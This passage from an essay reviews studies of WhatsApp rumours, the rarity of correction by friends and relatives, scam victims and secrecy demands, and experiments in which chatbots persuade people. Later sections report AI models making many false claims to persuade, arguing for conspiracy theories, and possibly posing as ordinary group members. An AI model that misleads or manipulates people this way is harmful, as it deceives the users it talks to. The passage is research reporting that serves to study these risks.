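People could see fewer rumours and still believe just as many for several reasons. Perhaps few people believed the rumours in the first place, or those who did would have believed them anyway because they suited their politics. A rumour could also reach people by other routes, such as a text message or a conversation with a cousin who had watched the video.

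The average also combines two opposite changes. Participants who normally received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received any became significantly worse. Ventura and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps the first group mostly missed rumours, while the second missed some of the little news they usually got. That would fit the European experiment in which following the news made people better at recognising false stories.

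The experiment may also have been too small to detect modest effects reliably, and Ventura and Tucker themselves call it "low-powered". If the participants were split evenly, a study of this size would detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations about four times in five but usually miss much smaller ones.

Suppose that 30% of people who see a rumour on WhatsApp come to believe it because they saw it, and that people's scores for rumours recalled and for rumours believed each typically vary by about one headline. By a rough calculation, the average participant would then have recalled 0.38 fewer false headlines and believed about 0.11 fewer (0.38 × 0.3). The experiment would have missed an effect that small about two times in three, so its result is compatible both with an acceptance rate close to zero and with one of nearly a third.

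Three weeks is also too short to show what years of such messages do to someone. The study relied on what people remembered seeing, and participants who knew they had avoided videos may have been quicker to say a headline was new to them. Most importantly for epistemic retreat, the treatment blocked a sister's video and a party activist's video alike, so it can't show whether people believe the sister more.

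### The 2024 experiments in three countries

The researchers then tried a stronger version before India's general election, South Africa's national election and Brazil's local elections, all in 2024. They enrolled 2,426 people, and 2,220 stayed to the end.

| Country | Enrolled | Final sample |
|---|---|---|
| India | 678 | 653 |
| South Africa | 820 | 742 |
| Brazil | 928 | 825 |

For four weeks, some participants avoided images, videos and audio, as in 2022. Others limited their total time on WhatsApp. Ventura and Tucker put the limit at five minutes a day, but the abstract of the preprint, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, puts it at ten. A control group changed its behaviour for only three days.

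The time limit comes closer to making people rely on their close contacts. In a talk also called *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, Ventura (2025) explained that people with only a few minutes would probably prioritise one-to-one chats and neglect the larger groups, where users tend to come across political content by chance. The researchers expected participants to become better at judging headlines because they would see fewer rumours and pay more attention to what they did read.

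As expected, participants saw less misinformation and less uncivil political discussion, but they also fell behind on political news. Their judgements of the headlines didn't improve, and their political attitudes didn't shift. They reported feeling happier and less anxious, particularly if they replaced WhatsApp with offline activities.

Now that there are three times as many participants, a large effect on beliefs looks unlikely, but there could still be a small one. If the three conditions were the same size, each had about 740 people, and a comparison between two of them would miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations about half the time. An effect of that size might matter to a campaign that reached a whole country.

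The results are a little discouraging for anyone thinking of using WhatsApp less. People who cut down saw fewer rumours, but they also saw less real news and ended up no better at telling the two apart.

### What happened to people who joined a party's group

In *The Effect of Social Media on Voters* (2023), the economist Kevin Carney ran an experiment that added WhatsApp messages instead of taking them away. Before the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, the two leading parties had set up thousands of local WhatsApp groups that anyone could join through a link. Carney recruited 3,056 WhatsApp users with Facebook adverts and offered each a link to a group belonging to one of the two parties, picked at random.

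About half clicked, and Carney randomly assigned these 1,491 people to three conditions. Some joined the real group. Others joined a copy in which members couldn't post and a program forwarded only what the party's officials had written. The rest joined neither. After about four weeks, 83% of participants answered a final survey.

Members of the full groups scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group on a quiz about true and false headlines. Most of the gain came from greater confidence in true stories, especially those about the party whose group they had joined. They were not much better at rejecting false ones. The result is some evidence against the idea that partisan WhatsApp groups mostly misinform their members.

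Among participants who started out roughly neutral between the parties, the groups also raised the rating of the group's party by 0.20 standard deviations relative to its rival. Participants didn't come to dislike the other side's supporters more. Carney (2022), in *How does social media influence democracy?*, warns that this might not hold elsewhere, because Tamil Nadu's two main parties grew out of the same movement and their supporters may have less to disagree about. The sample was also 93% male or of unreported gender, and everyone in it had chosen to click on the link.

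Political preferences shifted in Carney's study but not in the deactivation experiments, possibly because Carney's participants received a month of messages that mostly favoured one party. A Brazilian who stops watching videos may lose some from both camps, so the effects could cancel out. The Brazilian and three-country results therefore don't rule out persuasion through WhatsApp messages.

The comparison between the full groups and the copies is the most useful result for the question of AI. In the copies, party posts alone had no significant effect on knowledge or preferences. The full groups got about 113 posts a day, only seven of them from party officials. Despite the higher volume, participants were more likely to look at any given message there than in the copies. Ordinary members' messages seem to have produced most of the full groups' effect.

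Carney notes that these ordinary members probably didn't know each other outside the group. So messages from other members can sway people even when they aren't friends, and an automated account that passed for a member might have the same advantage. But the experiment can't show that people trusted members more than officials, because the full groups also offered more messages and a chance to reply, and either could explain the difference.

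### How far harmful messages travel

Liu and colleagues studied WhatsApp messages directly, whereas researchers in the experiments asked people what they saw. About 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, donated data from 5,953 WhatsApp groups, which contained 5,158,879 messages sent between October 2023 and June 2024. The median group had 104 members.

Most of these messages were not forwards, and only about 1.4% had been forwarded five or more times, the level the researchers call viral. A professional fact-checker reviewed 2,019 viral items from the first three months and classed 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda. Another 1,149 were ordinary content such as greetings, adverts and local news.

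Nobody, including WhatsApp, can trace a message's whole route. Liu and colleagues could see only when a message appeared in each donated group, and they took these groups to be about 2% of all groups in the area. They used the timing to guess which group had passed the message to which. They then modeled the full route as a tree, in which each group passes the message to *b* others and this repeats for *h* rounds, and looked for the values of *b* and *h* that best matched the partial routes they had pieced together.

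In such a tree, the last round contains roughly *b* to the power of *h* groups, so small differences in *b* and *h* become large differences in reach. The last column, calculated from the average *b* and *h*, shows these differences.

| Type of message | Breadth (*b*) | Depth (*h*) | Groups in last round, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | 730 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | 670 |
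| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | 560 |
| Ordinary viral content | 3.47 | 4.77 | 380 |
| Unclassified messages | 2.85 | 4.50 | 110 |

After allowing for group sizes, Liu and colleagues estimated that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the fact-checker looked only at items that were already viral, so every message labelled harmful had spread widely, while most unclassified messages had not. Harmful messages still reached nearly twice as many people as ordinary viral content, and the ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumption about the 2%. But the absolute numbers depend heavily on the model, which assumes, for example, that every group was equally likely to be in the sample.

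The data also exclude one-to-one chats and groups of five people or fewer, and donors chose which groups to share. So although the data show that a falsehood can spread far through medium-sized and large private groups, they don't measure how often one reaches a family chat.

### How much viral WhatsApp content is made by AI?

The first counts come from India. *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) drew on roughly two million WhatsApp messages. A related analysis by Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, manually examined more than 2,000 items that had gone viral between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, about half a percent, were recognisably AI-made. They included pictures that supposedly showed a new railway station in Ayodhya and a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims.

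These figures are three years old, and image and video generators have improved a lot since. Even so, reports from the 2024 elections mostly described a small role for AI. In India, most items people sent to a WhatsApp fact-checking helpline had been altered by simple methods, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. In South Africa, DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa’s 2024 elections* (2024) and Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa’s 2024 Elections* (2025) both found little AI-made disinformation.

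Gondwe (2025), in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections*, gives a more alarming account of the same election, based on 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups. Gondwe calls deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people, a major feature of the disinformation there. In one, Joe Biden appeared to threaten South Africa with sanctions, and in another, the rapper Eminem appeared to attack the ruling party. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Gondwe deliberately looked for political groups, and a few memorable videos can spread widely while making up a tiny share of all messages.

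The closest thing to a newer count comes from Brazil, where the fact-checking organisation Lupa found AI-made content in 39 of its checks in 2024 and 159 in 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The share of its checks involving AI-made content rose from 4.6% to 25%, partly because Lupa did fewer checks overall, about 640 instead of 850. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and may favour a striking deepfake over a dull false statistic. The items came from many platforms, and WhatsApp's share of the misinformation Lupa tracked fell from almost 90% to 46%, which Lupa attributes to false content spreading more widely across platforms. Before Brazil's 2026 election, Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated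 Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026), but that count doesn't show what share of viral political content was AI-made.

Public platforms offer another rough comparison. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified 12% of election images on X as AI-generated, but only about 1% of texts. Taken together, these figures support a plausible guess that AI makes between 5% and 25% of viral political images and videos on WhatsApp in late 2026. No one seems to have published a count that could narrow this range, and the share may well differ between countries.

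A larger share of AI content wouldn't necessarily mean more influence. Garimella argues that producing propaganda was never the hard part. The BJP had thousands of people making it long before image generators existed, and its real advantage is its distribution network. AI-made items may spread somewhat better than other fakes, though. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) analysed a set of public posts and found that the AI-made share was 1.56 times as high among viral images as among all images. For videos, the ratio was 1.25.

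The Indian counts also cover only widely forwarded items, and text is especially hard to recognise as AI-made. If a campaign's chatbot wrote a different message to every voter, researchers who look for viral content would miss those messages. Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* reports that a July 2026 assessment of election policies in Brazil found that neither WhatsApp nor Telegram had specific rules about campaigns using chatbots or avatars to simulate contact with real people.

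## When friends and relatives correct a falsehood or stop a scam

The election experiments changed how many rumours reached people on WhatsApp, but they provide less evidence about what happens after someone believes one. A cousin might point out that a video is five years old, or a daughter might ask why her father is buying gift cards to pay the tax office. If friends and relatives do this often and well, relying on them could be fairly safe even when false messages reach people easily.

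### Does it matter who makes the correction?

*Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Between 1,800 and 2,000 people took part in each country, but only about half passed the attention checks. Each participant gave the first name of someone they knew. The condition determined whether this person was a close friend or relative or a casual acquaintance, and whether they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with the participant's politics. Participants then read a false story that suited their own politics, followed by a correction, and imagined that the person they had named had sent the correction. In India and Pakistan, the correction could be a text, an image or a voice message.

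Participants were more willing to pass on a correction from a close friend or relative than one from an acquaintance. They were also more willing if the sender shared their politics, and the two effects were additive. The 2022 published version of *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* recommends that WhatsApp use these ties to spread fact-checks that are already circulating.

That finding is about spreading corrections and doesn't show that friends are better at changing minds. The advantage of close ties appeared only among participants who thought the correction was accurate. The correction's format did affect belief. Voice messages reduced belief in the false story more than text or images did, clearly in India and less certainly in Pakistan. Pasquetto and colleagues suggest this is because people are used to voice messages and find them more personal, but they didn't test either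 explanation.

The sender was also imaginary, and participants could say they would forward something without facing any consequences. The main comparison relied on how close participants said they were to the person, which wasn't randomly assigned. When the researchers compared the randomly assigned conditions, they found the same effect only among participants who had passed the attention checks.

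A close friend with the same politics is the best person to correct a falsehood, but is also likely to find the same false stories convincing. A politically mixed family may notice more falsehoods, even if each correction is less welcome.

### Does a better argument help?

Badrinathan and Chauchard (2023), in *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!*, tested several types of peer correction on about 5,100 people in India. The corrections substantially reduced belief in misinformation, including beliefs closely tied to group identity, and partisanship didn't consistently weaken the effect. Corrections apparently need very little evidence to work. Chauchard told Mare, Leiden University's newspaper, that lengthy corrections had worked no better than brief ones, and that people rarely bother to write long ones anyway.

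Another experiment supports this conclusion. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021), researchers corrected 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story. Blunt and hedged corrections worked about equally well, as did simple and detailed explanations. People who tended to think analytically and with an open mind accepted corrections more readily, whatever the style.

This is encouraging for ordinary relatives, who can weaken belief in a false story without being experts or giving evidence. But *Short corrective comments can help social media users to spot false information* (2024) found that comments wrongly calling accurate news false made readers trust that news less. A relative who dismisses a real health warning may therefore be about as persuasive as one who debunks a fake warning.

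The effects may also be smaller than the Indian experiment suggests. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about covid, six of them false. Some participants saw short comments debunking four of the false posts, others saw the same comments with a link to a news organisation's fact-check, and a control group saw no comments. Participants then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 3.

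| Country | Fall in average belief, comment only | Fall in average belief, comment with link |
|---|---|---|
| India | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Brazil | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 8.2% |

Only the 10.8% in India was statistically significant. British participants hardly believed the false posts to begin with, so corrections had little belief to reduce. Adding a link to a fact-check didn't reliably help, even though the preview showed its headline and publisher.

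Badrinathan worked on both studies, so the contrast between them isn't a dispute between rival teams. In the later study, the comments came from unfamiliar Facebook users, and the posts were all about covid in March 2021, when most people had already heard a lot about it. Corrections may work better in a chat among people who know each other. But neither experiment had a participant's own brother do the correcting, which is the case that matters most for epistemic retreat.

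In the later study, corrections worked about equally well whether or not participants trusted the news. The effects were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups, but there was no sign that people who distrust the news are unmoved by an ordinary person's comment.

### How often does anyone speak up?

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that a correction appeared, but members of real groups hardly ever post one. Garimella and colleagues examined viral WhatsApp messages in India, Indonesia and Colombia and recorded how group members had responded. They identified 275 pieces of misinformation (158 in the Indian groups, 53 in the Indonesian and 64 in the Colombian), of which group members had corrected one or two.

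One false story in Indonesia claimed that a student had died after eating chocolate straight after instant noodles. People kept forwarding it after the Indonesian Communication Agency had declared it false, and nobody in the groups objected. Fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275 posts, about a third. In those cases a relative could have corrected the post just by finding the fact-check and pasting it into the group.

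The true rate of correction is probably somewhat higher. The people classifying the posts saw only the ten messages before and after each one, so they may have missed later replies. The data also left out groups of fewer than six people and all one-to-one chats. Someone who sees an aunt share a hoax may well message her privately to avoid embarrassing her, or mention it at dinner.

The correction rate was much higher in a different set of groups. In *Community-Driven Fact-Checking on WhatsApp*, Garimella (2023) studied more than 400 private political groups in Uttar Pradesh, mostly made up of party workers who knew each other. Garimella searched for the word "fake", its misspellings and its translations, had people check the results, and estimated that members had corrected about 11% of the misinformation. Only 78 of the more than 30,000 users ever corrected anything.

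It isn't clear why the party groups did so much better. Party workers who know each other may feel responsible for what their group spreads, and a party has an interest in not looking foolish. Garimella found only three cases in which these groups corrected a falsehood that helped their own side, which fits that explanation.

People's own accounts suggest that correction is more common. In a survey of 6,068 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and France, about half said they had seen someone correct misinformation on social media, and 26% said they had done it themselves (ScienceUpFirst's *Who reports witnessing and performing corrections on social media* (2024)). The two kinds of evidence don't really conflict, because someone who objects to one false post and scrolls past many others can truthfully say they have corrected misinformation.

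### Why people keep quiet

Respect for elders is one likely reason. Nigerian interviewees told Pasquetto and colleagues that correcting seniors or people of higher status went against their culture. Consistent with this, almost half of the corrections in Garimella's private groups were polite, with phrases such as "Sir this is fake", and insults were rare. But neither the interviews nor the tone of the corrections measures the effect of deference. To measure it, researchers would have to compare how often people correct an elder with how often they correct a friend of their own age who posts the same falsehood.

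Deference to an elder is especially harmful when others also rely on that elder to check doubtful stories. For *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 low-income adults, who took such stories to elders, educated relatives or religious leaders when their own intuition wasn't enough. That is a sensible way to check a rumour from outside, but it can't help if the educated relative sent the rumour.

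The evidence for fear of conflict is somewhat better. Most of the people Pasquetto and colleagues interviewed in India and Nigeria said they would correct only close friends, because correcting anyone else would be uncomfortable and not their place. Only four of the 60 interviewees routinely corrected others. They were two journalists, a librarian and a retired professor, all of whom had been trained by their jobs to check things. In Garimella's data, too, correctors had interacted with the people they corrected far more than random pairs of members had. But correctors and the people they corrected were both unusually active members, so they would often have posted one after the other anyway.

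The fear has some basis. In one group in Garimella's study, a man whose post a fellow member had called fake demanded to know what the other hoped to achieve, and insisted that he had seen the story on television. In the private groups, 62% of the people corrected posted misinformation again, and Garimella found no change in their behaviour. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) studied 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, and found that they shared more partisan, toxic and low-quality content after another user corrected them. Correcting someone in public probably helps mainly the people reading along, while the corrector risks a hostile reply.

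A group member who sees a rumour go unanswered may then conclude that everyone accepts it, even when several people have doubts. One of the Pakistani interviewees said he stayed quiet when in doubt so that the matter wouldn't spread further. His silence does stop him from passing the rumour on, but it also hides his doubt from people who have already read it. None of these studies tested whether members take silence for agreement, so this is the most speculative of the explanations.

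Many people also stay silent because they believe the story or like what it implies. Others never see it because new messages in busy groups bury it within minutes. Some think correcting it is somebody else's job. One interviewee told Pasquetto and colleagues that "it is WhatsApp's responsibility to clean up these messages, not mine". Checking also takes time. A participant in Pakistan estimated that looking up a suspicious story on several news organisations' channels would take 15 to 20 minutes, which few people will spend on a forwarded video.

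### Why a rare correction does little, however good it is

The correction term in the formula for harm is itself the product of two numbers:

correction = share of accepted falsehoods that someone answers × share of believers whom the answer convinces

Studies of real groups measure the first number, and experiments measure something close to the second. Suppose 1,000 people each believed a false post in a group. The table shows how many would change their minds if everyone who saw the post also saw any correction to it. The top row uses the higher count, which is two corrections in 275 posts. The middle row uses the rate in the party groups, and the bottom row is invented.

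| Share of false posts answered | Answer convinces 10% | Answer convinces 50% | Answer convinces everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 11% | 11 | 55 | 110 |
| 50% | 50 | 250 | 500 |

At the correction rate in the viral-content study, even a correction that always worked would help only seven people in a thousand. One that convinced only one believer in ten would help 50 if somebody posted it half the time. Getting more people to say anything at all is therefore much more useful than teaching them to write better rebuttals. Chauchard has been experimenting with a red-flag button that could encourage this by letting a member signal doubt without writing anything.

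In the invented example earlier, an easily entered personal channel was no more harmful than a broadcast when friends caught 60% of accepted falsehoods. To catch that many, friends would have to answer at least 60% of the falsehoods, even if every correction worked. Private conversations that researchers can't see would have to be extremely common to close the gap between 60% and 11%, let alone 0.7%. For political and health rumours in group chats, it seems safer to assume that correction is close to zero.

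### Having someone to ask about a scam

Relatives have a stronger reason to speak up about fraud than about false news. An aunt who believes a false story about a politician won't notice any harm, but if she believes a fake tax inspector, she may lose her savings. She may also ask for advice before she pays, so nobody has to contradict her in front of the family.

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) examines what separates people who lose money to scams from people who don't. The FINRA Foundation (the educational arm of a body that regulates American brokers), the Better Business Bureau (BBB) and the Stanford Center on Longevity surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam on the BBB's website. Of these, 47% had ignored the scammer, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had engaged and lost money.

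Among those who engaged, people were more likely to lose money if they had nobody to discuss the offer with, or had somebody but chose not to discuss it. Victims were also less often married, more often widowed or divorced, and felt lonelier. On a scale from 3 to 9 that combined how often people felt left out, isolated or short of companionship, victims averaged 4.5 and the others 4.0. The difference is modest, and many victims weren't lonely.

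All of this is correlation, and it could mislead in several ways. The survey took place in August 2018, after the scams, some of which went back to 2015, so losing money may have made some victims lonelier, especially if they hid it from their families. People may also consult a friend because they already suspect something, and that suspicion might have saved them anyway. Among those who engaged with a scam but escaped, by far the most common explanation was a feeling that something wasn't right.

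The type of scam also matters. Nearly half of those who reported an online purchase scam had lost money, compared with 3% of those who reported a fake tax collector. Few people consult their family before buying something small online, so some of the apparent risk of not consulting anyone may come from fake online shops. The sample was also unusual, because under 2% of the more than 90,000 people invited completed the survey. People who never realised they had been cheated couldn't have reported it.

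I still expect a second opinion to help, because it comes from someone who isn't frightened or excited and may have heard of the trick.

In this survey, 9% of respondents who had already heard of the particular scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. News stories were the most common way of learning about scams, but more than 40% of respondents had learned about them by word of mouth. Friends can therefore warn someone who never watches the news, as long as one of them does.

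### When a bank or shop steps in

Companies and agencies sometimes intervene in scams, as a relative might. Of the respondents who had engaged with a scammer, 20% said that a company or agency had stepped in or tried to, for example when a bank teller questioned a withdrawal. Of that 20%, 51% avoided losing money, which DeLiema and colleagues call promising.

Among everyone in the survey who engaged, 30 out of every 53 people lost nothing, or about 57%, so people who got help from an organisation did slightly worse than average. The help may still have prevented losses. Tellers and cashiers usually step in when someone is about to hand over the money, and by then most of the people who would see through the scam by themselves have already done so. The survey doesn't show how many of the remaining customers would have paid without the teller, which could be nearly all of them or only two thirds.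 A bank could find out by training staff at randomly chosen branches to question suspicious payments, then comparing customers' losses at those branches with losses at the others.

### Why scammers demand secrecy

Scammers evidently see outside advice as a threat, because they work to prevent it. According to DeLiema and colleagues, many tell their targets not to speak to anyone, and some coach them on how to answer a bank teller's questions. In the formula's terms, the scammer has already achieved reach and acceptance, and secrecy keeps correction close to zero until the payment goes through.

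Time pressure and fear serve the same purpose. Respondents who lost money were more likely to say they had felt rushed or intimidated. One had believed he was talking to a sheriff's deputy who would arrest him immediately if he didn't comply. People who are rushed or frightened judge badly, and an hour's delay would give them time to calm down or call a relative.

Shame can keep people quiet even when nobody has told them to keep a secret. In the survey, 43% of those who had ignored the scammer thought fraud victims were gullible, and so did 36% of those who had lost money themselves. Someone who expects their family to think them gullible may prefer to say nothing, particularly after making a first payment.

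A demand for secrecy should also make the target more suspicious of the caller, because a real bank or tax office has little reason to forbid a customer to talk to her husband. Families can agree in advance to treat such a demand as a warning sign, just as some agree on a code word, so that nobody has to work it out while frightened. This doesn't help people who have no one to call, and those who distrust banks as well as strangers may dismiss a teller who tries to stop them.

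## One open conversation with a persuasive AI

In overt persuasion, an AI openly argues for a position, usually with nobody else in the conversation to object. A chatbot arguing about politics may need only ten minutes, whereas a scam that takes days gives a relative or a bank teller time to interrupt it. Experiments on overt persuasion measure how far an AI can change the views of people who have no tie to it, which gives a baseline for judging how much friendship, or the appearance of it, adds.

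### How far a conversation moves people

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign some of them to chat with an AI instructed to change their minds. The rest, the comparison group, either have no such chat or talk to an AI about something harmless. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers at the end, so 9 points means people who talked to the persuasive AI finished, on average, 9 points closer to its position than the comparison group.

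*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

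A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o also shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the gap in the British trials was only about three points, which a smaller experiment can easily miss.

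People usually have firmer views about presidential candidates than about transport policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The voters' preferences shifted by more than researchers typically observe after video adverts. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the shift didn't depend on hiding its purpose.

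*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots and campaign adverts in the same experiment. Comparing results from separate experiments can mislead because the participants differ. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of Americans who thought immigrants without legal status should qualify for cheaper in-state college fees by 13.5 percentage points. Chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. The chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven exchanges, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time people spent with them.

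### Champion debaters against the AI

Ordinary people are weak competition for an AI, so for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited professional canvassers, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

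| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each human persuader was, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

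All these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. The results show that an AI is better than a skilled stranger at arguing in a text chat, but not whether it is better than a friend or relative. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends can be unusually effective.

### Why so many facts persuade

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, and so did deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

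Giving the models details such as a participant's age, party or earlier opinions made them only slightly more persuasive, adding less than half a point on average. The models could still adapt to the person during the conversation by replying immediately to objections. A human expert may know the same facts but can't write several paragraphs of them in a second.

In the comparison with experts, the researchers tested this by slowing the AI down and shortening its messages. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants also thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. They felt less understood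 too, but that drop was only about half as large.

Slowing the AI reduced both its words and its facts, so this experiment can't fully separate their effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion. But in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the same instruction to use facts made three of the four models slightly more persuasive and reduced the effect of the fourth, GPT-4.1, from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The best-supported explanation of why AI changes opinions is that it supplies many facts, but supplying them doesn't work equally well for every model.

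This qualifies Barnes's concession that short attempts at persuasion by strangers don't work very well. That is true of slogans and thirty-second adverts, but a stranger with an answer to every objection can move people several points in ten minutes, without any personal trust. People who really do avoid such conversations therefore avoid more influence than Barnes's argument suggests.

People who have stopped following the news may be especially easy to persuade with facts. In the comparison with experts, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Both groups responded to the AI, so knowledge offers limited protection.

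### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check more than 466,000 claims that AIs made to people in the 2025 trials, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

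The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise the effect from 9.4 points to 15.9. Such an AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average one made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

The falsehoods don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model told to produce more facts probably makes false claims because it runs short of true ones that help its case.

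Listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Telling models to be truthful doesn't entirely solve the problem either. In the election experiments, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia. The commentators it quotes say such imbalances appear even when models are told to stick to the truth.

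An AI can also argue directly for a falsehood. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. The model could increase belief as well as reduce it, but it was much worse at promoting the theories when instructed to use only accurate information. Responsible companies can give their models that instruction, though propagandists would leave it out.

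The propagandist also wouldn't need a big company's best model. In the 2025 trials, the effect of a small model that anyone can download rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a second program picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. That matched the effect of a version of GPT-4o.

### Signing petitions and giving money

Signing a petition is closer to "acceptance" in the formula for harm than a shift on an opinion scale is. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AIs talked to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

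A conversation with the persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. That is one extra signature for every five to eight people.

The conversations increased signing mainly among participants who already supported the cause, and changed opinions mainly among those who didn't. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to use facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy, which let the model combine techniques such as emotional appeals and helping people plan the next step, raised signing by 23.7 points.

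This matters for someone who has withdrawn from public debate but kept strong opinions. An AI that couldn't change those opinions might still get the person to act on them. But a signature or a small donation takes little effort or money, so these figures are a poor guide to whether an AI could persuade someone to refuse a vaccine or hand over their savings.

The comparison with human experts also included a donation test. Fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children increased donations by 6.6 pence out of a £1 bonus, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

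### How quickly the effect fades

In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on people's opinions remained a month later. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect of their election conversations remained after more than a month. The effects fade, but they last a long time for a few minutes of chat.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had argued with an AI or a human expert five to ten months earlier. Among the participants who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave people from the fundraising experiment another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much these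 participants donated.

A conversation the week before an election could therefore matter much more than one in the spring. Nobody has yet shown whether a monthly conversation would maintain the effect, increase it, or eventually bore people. Even if the opinion fades, a vote or signature it led to still counts.

### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

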